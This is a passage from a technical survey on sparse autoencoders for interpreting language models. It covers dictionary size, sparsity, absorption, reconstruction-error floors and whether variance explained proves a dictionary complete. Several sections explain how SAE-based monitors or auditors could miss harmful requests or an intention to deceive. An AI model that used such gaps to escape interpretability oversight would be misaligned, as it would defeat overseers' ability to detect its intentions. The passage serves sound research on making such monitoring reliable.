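An SAE could represent a curve with a small, fixed group of latents, about as many as the dimensions the curve occupies. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for such groups in Llama 3.1 8B, using curved representations of concepts such as days, colors and temperatures. They examined only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. These SAEs preserved the curves but typically spread each one over many more latents than its dimensions required. The latents covered partly redundant ranges, and the curve was not visible in any single latent. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that fired on years ending in a particular digit and others that carried information about the decade.

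Bhalla and colleagues recovered some curves by grouping latents that tend to fire together or to exclude one another. They found known curves for temperature and political bias, and a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Grouping latents by the directions of their dictionary vectors worked poorly, because the vectors for different parts of a curve can point in very different directions. The researchers call grouping by firing patterns a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts interfere with it.

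Treating a curve as a set of separate directions also causes trouble when researchers edit activations. On a circle, the midpoint between two opposite positions is the centre, which represents no position. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that moving an activation in a straight line from one weekday to another produced outputs far from the model's usual ones, while moving it along the fitted curve did not.

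*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) uses latents that are quadratic functions of the activation. One such latent can cover a whole circle, because $x_1^2+x_2^2$ is constant around it. Combining several squared terms in each latent lowered reconstruction error in language models. But a latent with the same strength everywhere on the circle indicates only that the activation is on the circle, so its position there must be found from other information.

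A simple curve can also be an incomplete description. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a helix for character counts in Llama 3.1 8B. The model's line breaks missed the target width by an average of 13.5 characters. Training the model to bring its activations closer to an ideal helix, without any feedback on its outputs, reduced the error to 7.3 characters. Copying just the improved helix into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9, so most of the improvement depended on changes outside the helix's three dimensions.

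## Choosing the granularity of a sparse autoencoder

Haiku's counting latents covered similar ranges of characters in dictionaries of different sizes. Many other latents change as the dictionary grows, so anyone training an SAE has to choose a dictionary size. The other main choice is how many latents may be active per token, called L0. TopK sets this number exactly. BatchTopK, a variant common in recent work, keeps the largest latent activations across a batch of tokens, so L0 is an average and need not be a whole number.

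### Merging, splitting and absorption

A small dictionary or a low L0 makes the concept merging described earlier more likely. Larger dictionaries cause other problems. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) describe a latent for punctuation marks that splits into separate latents for commas, periods and question marks. Each new latent is easy to interpret, but none represents punctuation in general.

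In absorption, the general latent remains but doesn't fire on some inputs that fit its concept. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on a small model of children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because another latent covered that name. A latent for harmful requests could likewise fail to fire on requests about poison if a more specific latent covered them. An auditor who monitored only the general latent would miss those requests.

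Sparsity explains the gaps. Representing "Lily" with a general latent and a specific one takes two active latents, but the specific one alone gives an equally good reconstruction if its dictionary vector already includes the "female" direction. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) proves a stronger result for an idealized SAE whose encoder always finds the best code. In an optimal dictionary, no latent fires only when another one does, unless their dictionary vectors point in the same direction. An SAE that splits a hierarchy is therefore poor evidence that the model itself has no hierarchy.

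Dorrell also shows that splitting has no natural stopping point before the dictionary memorizes the data. As with the circle, extra latents reduce the total strength needed, so an optimal dictionary with enough latents can have one for each data point's direction.

### What larger dictionaries add

If larger dictionaries only split the concepts of smaller ones, a small dictionary would be coarse but complete. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), using SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents. They added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If adding a latent lowers the error, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If adding it raises the error, the smaller SAE already covered the latent's information, and the combined reconstruction counts it twice.

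Adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one tended to lower the reconstruction error when the latents' dictionary vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every vector in the smaller SAE. Smaller dictionaries therefore miss some information entirely. Bussmann and colleagues report that when a dictionary doubles in size, about a third of the larger dictionary's latents represent new concepts.

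Other latents in the larger SAEs resembled combinations of several latents from smaller SAEs. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents, one for each color and shape, needs two active latents to represent a blue square. A dictionary of nine can give each combination its own latent, so a blue square needs only one. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the dictionary vectors of the first. It decomposed a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

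They conclude that no dictionary size is canonical, meaning that none yields a unique and complete list of indivisible concepts, and they recommend trying several sizes for each task. The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is strong. The Einstein result is less conclusive, because a vector can be written as a sum of readable parts even if the model doesn't build it from those parts. Incompleteness alone matters for safety, because a larger dictionary might have a latent for deception that a smaller one lacks.

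### Choosing by description length

Ayonrinde and colleagues choose among SAEs by description length, the number of bits needed to send the code. Their bound of $k(B+\log_2 M)$ bits per token increases with both the number of active latents, $k$, and the dictionary size, $M$. For the GPT-2 SAE described earlier, with 65 of 25,000 latents active, doubling the dictionary adds one bit per active latent, or 65 bits. After doubling, each active latent takes about 22.6 bits, so the larger dictionary shortens the description only if it reaches the same error with at least three fewer active latents.

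In the full procedure, the researcher fixes an acceptable error and trains SAEs of different sizes that meet it. They then round the latents' strengths as coarsely as the error allows, compute the entropy of each latent's rounded strengths, and pick the SAE with the lowest total entropy. On images of handwritten digits, the strengths needed about 5 bits each, and the chosen SAE had latents for pen strokes that several digits share. Narrower SAEs with more active latents learned small fragments, while wider ones with fewer active latents learned something close to whole digits.

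Minimizing description length can also limit splitting. Suppose concepts A and B each occur in 10% of inputs. An SAE can represent them with two latents, one for each concept, or with three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both".

| How often A and B occur together | Latents | Average number active | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | A, B | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 1% of inputs | only A, only B, both | 0.19 | 0.95 |
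| 8% of inputs | A, B | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 8% of inputs | only A, only B, both | 0.12 | 0.69 |

Minimizing the number of active latents always favors the three-latent code, whereas minimizing bits favors it only when A and B occur together often enough. The codes differ in bits because each latent is coded separately, which Ayonrinde and colleagues require so that people can understand each latent on its own. An ideal coder that handled the latents jointly would need the same number of bits for either code, since both identify the same four possibilities.

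In the forum version of their paper, Ayonrinde and colleagues distinguish this kind of splitting from the useful kind, such as when a "mathematical terminology" latent splits into quantifiers, category theory and other topics. But someone using their method still has to choose the acceptable error. If they measure it as squared error, a rare concept hardly affects whether an SAE stays within that limit.

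### Too few active latents

Researchers usually plot error against L0 and prefer the SAE with the lower error at a given L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that this comparison can lead researchers to reject a correct dictionary. They built synthetic activations from 50 known concepts, of which 11 were active on average, and an SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all of them. When they allowed only five active latents, a trained SAE had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct dictionary.

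A smaller experiment shows how the trained SAE does this. It used five concepts, with two active on average, and the first concept tended to occur with each of the others. The researchers started training from the correct dictionary but lowered L0 from 2 to 1.8. The latents for the other four concepts took on some of the first concept's direction. Since the first concept is often present when these latents fire, this lowers the average error when the first concept's own latent can't fire. When the researchers made the correlations negative, the four latents took on a negative amount of that direction instead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a "French poetry" latent might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

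Too high an L0 also mixed concepts, but many latents stayed correct, whereas too low an L0 affected every latent. SAEs whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training learned the right concepts, but those whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 did not fully recover from the low start.

Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real model, so the researchers looked for an indirect sign of mixing. If many latents contain some of the same concepts, their dictionary vectors $d_i$ should be more alike. The researchers therefore average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the M vectors:

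$$c_{\mathrm{dec}}=\frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}|\cos(d_i,d_j)|.$$

In SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B and on Llama 3.2 1B, this average rose sharply for both models when L0 fell below about 200. On a benchmark of over 100 tasks, probes restricted to a few latents also performed best at an L0 near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

The two measures agree, which is good evidence that many SAEs use too few active latents. The evidence for a single correct L0 is weaker. For one Gemma layer, the average cosine similarity was nearly flat over a wide range, and for another, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others. The researchers recommend the measure mainly for ruling out bad L0 values. There can also be a single correct number of active latents only if there is a definite list of concepts, which there isn't if "blue square" could be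 either one concept or two.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also point out that description length can't select L0 for a dictionary of fixed size, because the method compares SAEs with nearly equal error, and changing L0 changes the error. A higher L0 also makes the explanation of each token longer. With 200 active latents, an analyst has 200 labels to read for every token, and the bound on description length is 4,400 bits.

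### Nested and adaptive dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues avoid choosing a single dictionary size by training several nested dictionaries at once. They call the result a Matryoshka SAE, after the Russian dolls. For sizes $m_1<m_2<\dots<m_n$, the first $m_i$ latents have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, and training minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x-\hat{x}_{m_i}\|^2$$

plus a term that revives unused latents. Suppose the latent for female words is in the smallest dictionary and the one for "Lily" is only in a larger one. If the general latent stopped firing on "Lily", the smallest dictionary's error would rise, so training has less reason to create the gap.

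In a toy hierarchy, a Matryoshka SAE's general latents kept firing alongside its specific ones, unlike a standard SAE's. On Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 40, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and slightly more reconstruction error. The researcher still has to choose L0 and the sizes of the nested dictionaries, and the smallest dictionary may be narrow enough to merge concepts. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same latents across training runs or sparsity levels.

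Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, instead vary the number of active latents with the text. A language model rated the complexity of texts from 0 to 10, and a linear probe learned to predict the rating from the activation. If c is the predicted complexity, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the number of active latents is

$$k=k_{\min}+\frac{k_{\max}-k_{\min}}{1+e^{-s(c-0.5)}},$$

where s controls how sharply k rises. Yao and colleagues report better reconstructions than fixed-sparsity SAEs across ten language models. In one illustration, the number of active latents rose from 103 for the simplest texts to 394 for the most complex, while a standard SAE used 80 throughout. That pair of SAEs can't isolate the benefit of adapting, because the adaptive one used more latents even on the simplest texts.

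Allocating latents by complexity is also questionable for safety work, because a bluntly worded threat may be simple text and so could get very few latents.

### The cost of one concept per latent

Mencattini and colleagues treat the mixing of concepts as a third quantity alongside rate and distortion. In their model, an activation is the sum of the directions $v_\ell$ of the concepts present. For an SAE with m latents and dictionary vectors $d_i$, they define

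$$R=\mathbb{E}\|z\|_0,\qquad D=\mathbb{E}\|x-\hat{x}\|^2,\qquad P=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\Big(1-\max_\ell \cos^2(d_i,v_\ell)\Big).$$

R is the average number of active latents and D is the squared error. P, the polysemanticity, is 0 when every dictionary vector points along a single concept and 0.5 when every latent mixes two perpendicular concepts equally.

Their first theorem is that a stricter limit on P can never lower the rate needed to reach a given distortion. This holds for any data, but only because a stricter limit leaves fewer SAEs to choose from, and the extra cost can be zero. To calculate the cost, they make four assumptions:

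1. The concept directions are perpendicular and have length 1.
2. The SAE has no bias terms.
3. In dictionaries with one concept per latent, the encoder and decoder share their weights.
4. Each latent stands for a plain sum of concepts, so a reconstruction contains each concept either fully or not at all.

They prove that the third assumption costs no generality given the first and fourth. For a dictionary with one concept per latent, it then follows that

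$$D+R=\mathbb{E}\|c\|_0,$$

where the right-hand side is the average number of concepts present. Each concept in an input either has an active latent, which adds 1 to the rate, or is missing from the reconstruction, which adds 1 to the squared error. If inputs contain three concepts on average and two latents fire, the error is 1.

A dictionary that merges concepts can do better. Suppose one with a rate of at most k reaches an error $D_\infty$ that no one-concept-per-latent dictionary can match at that rate. Any one-concept-per-latent dictionary that does match it must then pay a "rate tax":

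$$R\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\|c\|_0-\delta\ >\ k,$$

where δ is the largest error up to $D_\infty$ that such a dictionary can have. For example, suppose two concepts occur together in half of all inputs and never apart, so the average number of concepts is 1. A merged latent has a rate of 0.5 and no error. Two separate latents also give no error, but at a rate of 1. Keeping only one of them gives a rate of 0.5 and an error of 0.5.

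Merging can pay even when concepts sometimes occur apart. Mencattini and colleagues work through a case with three concepts and only two latents. Suppose the best dictionary with one concept per latent represents concepts 2 and 3. Replacing the latent for concept 2 with one for concepts 1 and 2 together lowers the error exactly when

$$p_{12}+p_{123}>p_2+p_{23},$$

where each p is the probability that exactly the listed concepts are present. In other words, merging pays when more than half of the inputs with concept 2 also contain concept 1.

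They conclude that joint occurrence, rather than correlation, drives merging. For example, when three independent concepts each occur in 60% of inputs, merging two of them lowers the error from 0.60 to 0.48. But most concepts in text are rare, and a rare concept that accompanies another more than half the time is strongly correlated with it, so the two explanations may often agree in practice. The fourth assumption also rules out the partial mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found.

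P can't be calculated for a real model because its true concepts are unknown. Mencattini and colleagues therefore tested nine measures from SAEBench, a set of SAE benchmarks, as substitutes. They compared pairs of SAEs in which the first had at least as many active latents and at least as much error as the second, and expected the first to mix concepts less. A random measure would get half the pairs wrong. On TopK SAEs for Gemma, the best measure, probing with a few latents, got 35% wrong. AutoInterp, in which a language model judges how interpretable the latents are, got 89% wrong. On ReLU SAEs, only the splitting measure did better than chance.

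The result is only weak evidence against AutoInterp, because even a perfect measure of mixing could fail the test. The theorem concerns the best possible SAE within given limits on rate and error, but an SAE with more active latents and more error may be worse in every way.

### Two concepts that never occur apart

An SAE can reconstruct all its training data perfectly and still lose a distinction that matters later. Let $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular unit vectors for two concepts, and suppose every training activation contains both or neither. An SAE with one latent can use the dictionary vector $(u+v)/\sqrt2$ and an encoder that projects activations onto the same direction.

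| Activation | In training data | Strength of latent | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u + v | Yes | 1.41 | u + v | 0 |
| u | No | 0.71 | (u + v)/2 | 0.5 |
| v | No | 0.71 | (u + v)/2 | 0.5 |

Let u be a dangerous topic, such as nerve agents, and v a harmful aim. A doctor's question about treating nerve-agent poisoning produces u without v, while a question about a neighbor's daily routine from someone planning to attack them produces v without u. Both questions get the same code, so a monitor that uses the code has to flag both or neither. The lower strength of 0.71 doesn't show that one concept is absent, because a weak instance of both, (u + v)/2, gives the same value.

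A different encoder could respond to u alone and still make no errors in training. The doctor's question would then have the same code as a request with both the topic and the aim, while the attacker's question would activate nothing.

Allowing a second latent wouldn't solve this, because one latent already gives zero error and the sparsity penalty discourages using another. The SAE needs training data in which the concepts occur separately, which supports Mencattini and colleagues' view that mixing is partly a problem with the data. A few such examples may not be enough. If 1% of the texts about the topic lacked the harmful aim, the merged latent would still capture 99.7% of the squared length of these activations.

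### Choosing for a stated purpose

None of these criteria depends on which distinctions an auditor needs. To choose a granularity that separates harmful aims from dangerous topics, a researcher would first need labelled examples with only a harmful aim, only a dangerous topic, both, and neither. The researcher would also have to decide how many mistakes are acceptable. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1% of harmful aims, the researcher would need about 300 independent examples of harmful aims, and the detector would have to catch them all. Harmful aims with innocent topics would need a separate test.

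The next step would be to train SAEs with different dictionary sizes and values of L0, and compare a classifier given only the code with one given the original activation. If both classifiers fail, a finer code is unlikely to help, and the researcher should try another layer or a better classifier. Otherwise, the researcher can pick the lowest-rate SAE that passes. If auditors will record only which latents fired, the classifier should be given only that information. The researcher can also train an SAE specifically to preserve the chosen distinction.

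The test examples should come from the kind of text people will use the SAE on. When Dorrell checked an SAE trained on English web text, no pair among 3,700 latents broke the conditions for an optimal dictionary on that text. On French, German and code, some pairs broke them, often because one latent now fired only when another did. A granularity that suits one dataset may therefore not suit another.

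Leask and colleagues' results favor larger dictionaries for finding concepts that nobody has thought to label, but they don't establish a size at which it would be safe to stop enlarging the dictionary.

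## What sparse autoencoders leave in the reconstruction error

Enlarging an SAE's dictionary lowers its reconstruction error, but experiments suggest that the error levels off well above zero. An auditor could ignore the remaining error if it were noise that the model doesn't use, but otherwise it could contain a concept that matters for safety.

### The error floor

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4's activations. The share of variance left unexplained, L, fell roughly as a power law in the number of latents n, but the fit improved substantially when they added a term that doesn't depend on n. With k latents active, their formula is

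$$L(n,k)=0.607\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017+0.042\ln k)}+0.267\,k^{-0.085}.$$

The second term is the floor. With 128 active latents, the formula gives these values:

| Latents | Error that shrinks with size | Floor | Total unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 15.9% | 17.7% | 33.6% |
| 1 million | 10.0% | 17.7% | 27.7% |
| 16 million | 5.4% | 17.7% | 23.1% |
| 1 billion | 2.2% | 17.7% | 19.9% |

The last row is an extrapolation, since the largest SAE in the study had 16 million latents. Using more active latents lowers the floor only slowly, from 19.9% at k = 32 to 17.7% at k = 128. (The formula stops working when k approaches the number of dimensions, because reconstruction then becomes trivial.)

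Gao and colleagues were not sure there should be a floor. One explanation they offer is that activations contain some unstructured noise, which no dictionary can represent sparsely. As a control, they trained SAEs on Gaussian data with as many dimensions as GPT-2's activations. According to a survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the error on this data fell roughly as $n^{-0.04}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, compared with $n^{-0.26}$ for real GPT-2 activations. Halving the error would therefore take about 14 times as many latents for GPT-2 and about 34 million times as many for the noise. Error from a noisy component would look like a constant over any range of SAE sizes that people can train.

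So the floor may be a very slow decline. It also describes one family of SAEs, and a different method might do better.

In the splice test described earlier, the reconstruction error reduced GPT-4's performance to that of a model trained with 10% of its compute. Larger language models also needed larger SAEs to reach the same error at a given k.

### Random errors of the same size

In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether an SAE's errors affect GPT-2 small's predictions more than random errors of the same size. For each activation x with reconstruction x̂, Gurnee picked a random point at the same distance from x as x̂, replaced x with each, and measured how much the next-token predictions changed. The reconstruction changed them about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, depending on the layer. The gap remained when Gurnee replaced only one token's activation, so it didn't come from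 errors accumulating over the text.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, replied that the random errors were an unfair baseline. Gurnee's random points were isotropic, meaning all directions were equally likely, whereas real activations vary much more along some directions than others. If the output depended on only 77 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, about 90% of an isotropic error's squared length would lie in dimensions that don't affect the output.

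Their replacement baseline moves the activation the same distance along

$$d=x_1-x_2,$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are random draws from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. They also tried using two real activations from other texts. An earlier baseline had used the difference between another activation and x itself. Moving in that direction partly erases x, which changes the output more and makes SAE errors look better by comparison.

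Each new baseline generally changed predictions about as much as the SAE did. The effects were nearly the same in layer 6 but differed considerably in other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why. They also acknowledge that their averages over 2 million tokens may be too simple a summary.

Gurnee's measurement holds up, since Lee and Heimersheim reproduced it with isotropic errors, but we can no longer conclude from it that SAE errors are unusually harmful for their size. An SAE error that does about as much damage as a change from one real activation to another is still not inert noise, because the difference between real activations is made of things the model represents, such as topic and grammar.

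The size of an error is also a poor guide to its effect. Lee and Heimersheim tested end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions, sometimes along with its activations. When they moved activations along these SAEs' error directions, the model's predictions changed little up to a distance of about 50, then changed sharply. For comparison, two real activations in the layer they tested are about 82 apart on average.

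### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the error vector $e=x-\hat x$ directly. Using 329 published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted linear regressions on 150,000 activations and tested the regressions on another 97,000.

They first predicted the squared length of the error from the activation, and the predictions explained 70% to 95% of the variation. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity or the activation's length, did much worse except in the first few layers.

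Missing concepts would produce this result. Suppose the error is a sum of perpendicular concept directions $y_i$ that the dictionary lacks, and that concept i has strength $s_i$ when present and zero otherwise. Let $a=\sum_i s_i y_i$. If the directions are also perpendicular to everything the dictionary does represent, then

$$a\cdot x=\sum_{i\ \text{present}} s_i^2=\|e\|^2,$$

so a linear regression can predict the squared length exactly. But the length would also be predictable if the SAE simply did worse on certain kinds of text, for whatever reason.

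Next, they predicted the error vector itself with a linear map, $e\approx Bx+b$. The regression explained between 15% and 72% of the variation, averaged over the vector's entries. The map did more than correct for reconstructions that are too short. The reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, but a map that only restored the missing length would predict an error pointing in the same direction as $x$, and the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

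Engels and colleagues divide the reconstruction error into a linear error, which a linear map can predict from the activation, and a nonlinear error, which is the rest. The linear error shows that the SAE misses information that is easy to extract. If the SAE lacks a concept that has its own direction, a linear map can predict the resulting error by copying the activation's component along that direction.

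The two parts respond differently to dictionary size. For SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with about 60 active latents, the fitted curve for the total unexplained variance is

$$0.186+2.708\,n^{-0.317}.$$

This gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million, with a floor of 18.6%. Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4 gives a floor of 18.9% for the same number of active latents. The two floors are close, but this may be a coincidence because the models, layers and types of SAE differ.

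At 16,384 latents, the linear and nonlinear errors were each around 15% or 16% of the activation's variance. As the dictionary grew, the linear error shrank while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant, both on average and on individual tokens. The nonlinear part would make up about 70% of the error at a million latents, according to the fitted curve. Allowing more active latents reduced the nonlinear error, and in some other layers it also fell somewhat as the dictionary grew.

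Larger SAEs mostly had high reconstruction error on the same tokens as smaller ones. A researcher can therefore use a small SAE to find text that a much larger one will also reconstruct badly.

Engels and colleagues tested how each part of the error affects the model's output by splicing in the reconstruction plus that part. Restoring either part recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to the part's size, with perhaps a little extra for the linear part. The nonlinear error, which larger dictionaries barely reduce, therefore also affects the model's output.

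### Absent concepts, encoder errors and dense structure

Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three sources:

$$e=\underbrace{\sum_{i\ \text{absent}} w_i y_i}_{\text{absent concepts}}+\underbrace{\sum_{i\ \text{learned}}(w_i y_i-\hat w_i\hat y_i)}_{\text{introduced error}}+\text{dense part}.$$

The first term contains absent concepts, which have no latent. The second, introduced error, comes from concepts the SAE has learned but represents with the wrong strength $\hat w_i$ or direction $\hat y_i$. The dense part is anything a few directions cannot represent, such as noise or some kinds of nonlinear structure. Engels and colleagues suggest that the linear error consists mostly of absent concepts and the dense part, while the nonlinear error consists mostly of introduced error.

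There is good evidence that the linear error contains concepts missing from the dictionary, because that error shrinks as the dictionary gains latents. It is much less clear whether the nonlinear error also contains them. A new SAE trained on the linear error left 54% of that error's variance unexplained, while one trained on the nonlinear error left 59%. Latents from the nonlinear error also scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. These differences are consistent with the nonlinear error containing fewer missing concepts, but they are small. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error still explained 41% of its variance, with latents nearly as interpretable as the others, so it could well be finding concepts there.

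Encoder failure is easier to test, because a researcher can keep the dictionary and replace the encoder. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, which adds latents one at a time and adjusts their strengths to fit each activation. With the same number of active latents, gradient pursuit reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed.

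This result weakens the case that the autoencoder introduces most of the nonlinear error, since a better encoder should reduce introduced error. But the dictionary vectors themselves could be wrong, which no encoder can fix. The limit on active latents could also force errors, and gradient pursuit doesn't always find the best combination. The experiment shows that the original encoder's poor choices don't cause most of the error, at least when compared with the combinations gradient pursuit can find.

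The split has a more basic limitation, which is that an absent concept can show up as nonlinear error if its direction overlaps with others. Take three concepts in two dimensions:

$$y_1=(1,0),\qquad y_2=(0,1),\qquad y_3=(1,1)/\sqrt2.$$

Each of the three concepts is independently present in the same small fraction of inputs. Suppose an SAE has latents for the first two, with thresholds high enough that neither fires on the third. Ignoring rare inputs with several concepts, the error is the third concept's contribution. A linear map can't isolate that contribution because the first two concepts also have components along $y_3$. The best linear prediction explains exactly half of the error's variance. The other half counts as nonlinear error, although the SAE's only flaw is that it lacks a latent for one ordinary concept.

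Superposition makes this kind of overlap likely in real models, and simulations by Engels and colleagues show how much it affects their method. In one, they treated an SAE's reconstructions as activations, so that they knew every concept in them. They removed some latents and added noise either to the activations, to imitate the dense part, or to the reconstructions, to imitate introduced error. The method worked well, and its estimates of the dense part and the introduced error correlated with the added noise at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively. In the other simulation, they built activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions. The method then found nonlinear error even when they only removed concepts and added no noise. They consider random directions an unrealistic model of activations, which is plausible, but nobody knows how closely real concepts resemble either simulation.

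Reconstructions of the attention output, the MLP output and the previous layer's residual stream each predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error. The SAE's own reconstruction predicted 50%, but this figure is misleading because the nonlinear error is calculated from that reconstruction.

More latents can therefore remove one part of the error but little of the rest, and a weak encoder is unlikely to explain most of what remains. The remainder could come from overlapping concepts missing from the dictionary, badly learned dictionary vectors or dense structure, and the data don't distinguish between these. Curved representations like Haiku's line-length count could also contribute, if the SAE gives them too few latents to follow the curve accurately.

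### Dictionaries trained on one field

If a general SAE lacks concepts from a particular field, training one of the same size on that field alone should reduce the error there. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) tested this on layer 20 of Gemma 2 in *Resurrecting the Salmon*. They compared SAEs trained on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers with Gemma Scope, the general-purpose SAEs that Engels and colleagues had used. On medical text, the specialized SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance at every level of sparsity, and replacing the model's activations with their reconstructions damaged its predictions less.

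The remaining error was smaller and less linearly predictable, as expected if the new latents had captured missing concepts. Some of these latents had specific medical meanings, such as infectious mononucleosis or the hair cells of the inner ear. However, most of the training text came from multiple-choice exam questions in a uniform format, so part of the gain may come from adapting to that format.

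In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) run a cleaner test because they leave the general SAE unchanged. They train a second SAE, with 1,024 latents and about five active per token, to predict the first one's error on text from one field. The new reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs. The table shows their results on Qwen2.5-7B activations, with the general SAE trained on educational web pages.

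| Text | Variance explained, general SAE | With the added latents |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% |
| UN debates | 69.3% | 77.4% |
| Educational web pages | 71.9% | 71.7–71.9% |

On Russian text, the extra latents removed half the error and lowered the language model's prediction loss from 4.72 to 2.06 in a splice test. Five more active latents out of about 60 would ordinarily make little difference, so most of the gain must come from what the new latents represent. Adding 1,024 latents directly to the original dictionary and training only those worked about as well on the UN debates, which suggests the missing latents matter more than the method of adding them.

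Retraining the whole SAE on UN debates raised the variance it explained on those debates to 85% but lowered the variance it explained on web pages to 51.5%. With a fixed number of latents, an SAE that covers one field better can lose concepts from others. Common curved features might also use up latents that could have represented rare concepts, a risk that Michaud and colleagues analyzed.

The missing concepts can matter for safety. O'Neill and colleagues cite work by Kissane and others, who found that SAEs trained on ordinary web text lacked features for a chat model's refusals, whereas SAEs trained on chat data had them. An auditor can look for such gaps without labelled concepts by comparing the error on different types of text. The drop from 72% on web pages to 46% on Russian is a clear warning, but a single missing concept in otherwise familiar text would not cause such a drop.

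### Measurements on newer models

SAEs score highly in splice tests on newer models. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), SAEs with 65,536 latents on Qwen3-8B scored 0.991 to 0.993 for preserving prediction loss and about 0.985 for preserving the full distribution of predictions. Like the 98.2% for GPT-4's SAE, these scores use the lenient zero-activation baseline, so they can't show that the error floor has gone away.

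Such scores also barely distinguish between SAEs. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE trained on 5 million tokens recovered 99.5% of the loss, and one trained on 500 million recovered 99.7%. Both used more than 1,700 active latents per token, far too many for a person to read.

Reconstruction error remains substantial. For Gemma 3 1B on image captions, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports residuals of 0.28 with 32 active latents and 0.20 with 128, presumably as shares of the total.

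Researchers can also use circuit tracing to estimate how much a model relies on what a dictionary misses. They replace the model's MLPs with sparse substitutes, add "error nodes" for whatever the substitutes fail to reproduce, and trace how the input influences the output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a 2025 experiment on an 18-layer model that used 10 million latents, each of which read from one layer and contributed to the substitute MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Paths through at least one error node carried about 39% of the influence. When each layer had a separate substitute, with the same total number of latents, the figure was 63%. Part of the difference may arise because paths in the first version are shorter and so have fewer chances to pass through an error node.

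According to the survey, these percentages should not be treated as estimates of a single unexplained fraction, because variance, prediction loss and influence along paths measure different things. For the split between linear and nonlinear error, the survey still relies on measurements by Engels and colleagues from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. It is an open question whether the nonlinear part is equally hard to reduce in current frontier models.

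## Whether variance explained can show that a dictionary is complete

An auditor whose dictionary leaves very little error might reason like this:

1. The dictionary explains nearly all the variance in the model's activations.
2. It therefore has latents for all the concepts in those activations.
3. None of its latents represents an intention to deceive.
4. The model therefore has no such intention.

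(A model trained on novels will have latents for deception as a topic, so the auditor has to look for something narrower.)

Variance explained is relevant only to the step from statement 1 to statement 2, and it is weak evidence even for that. A dictionary can score well while missing much of the activation, and it can reconstruct activations well using latents that match no concept. Statement 3 also requires correct labels, and statement 4 requires that the auditor examined the right layers and texts.

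### One direction can supply most of the score

In many language models, one direction in the activations holds far more variance than any other. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) examined the middle layers of ten models and found that this direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. Early MLPs produce them, and they make attention heads attend to the tokens that carry them. The model needs them, but they depend very little on the text's content.

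Let w be the share of the variance along the strongest direction. The total unexplained share U is then a weighted average of the unexplained shares along that direction and everywhere else:

$$U_{\text{total}}=w\,U_{\text{strongest}}+(1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}.$$

SAEs reconstruct such a strong signal almost perfectly. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, it contributed less than 0.3% of the total error. Setting $U_{\text{strongest}}$ to zero gives

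$$\frac{U_{\text{rest}}}{U_{\text{total}}}\approx\frac{1}{1-w}.$$

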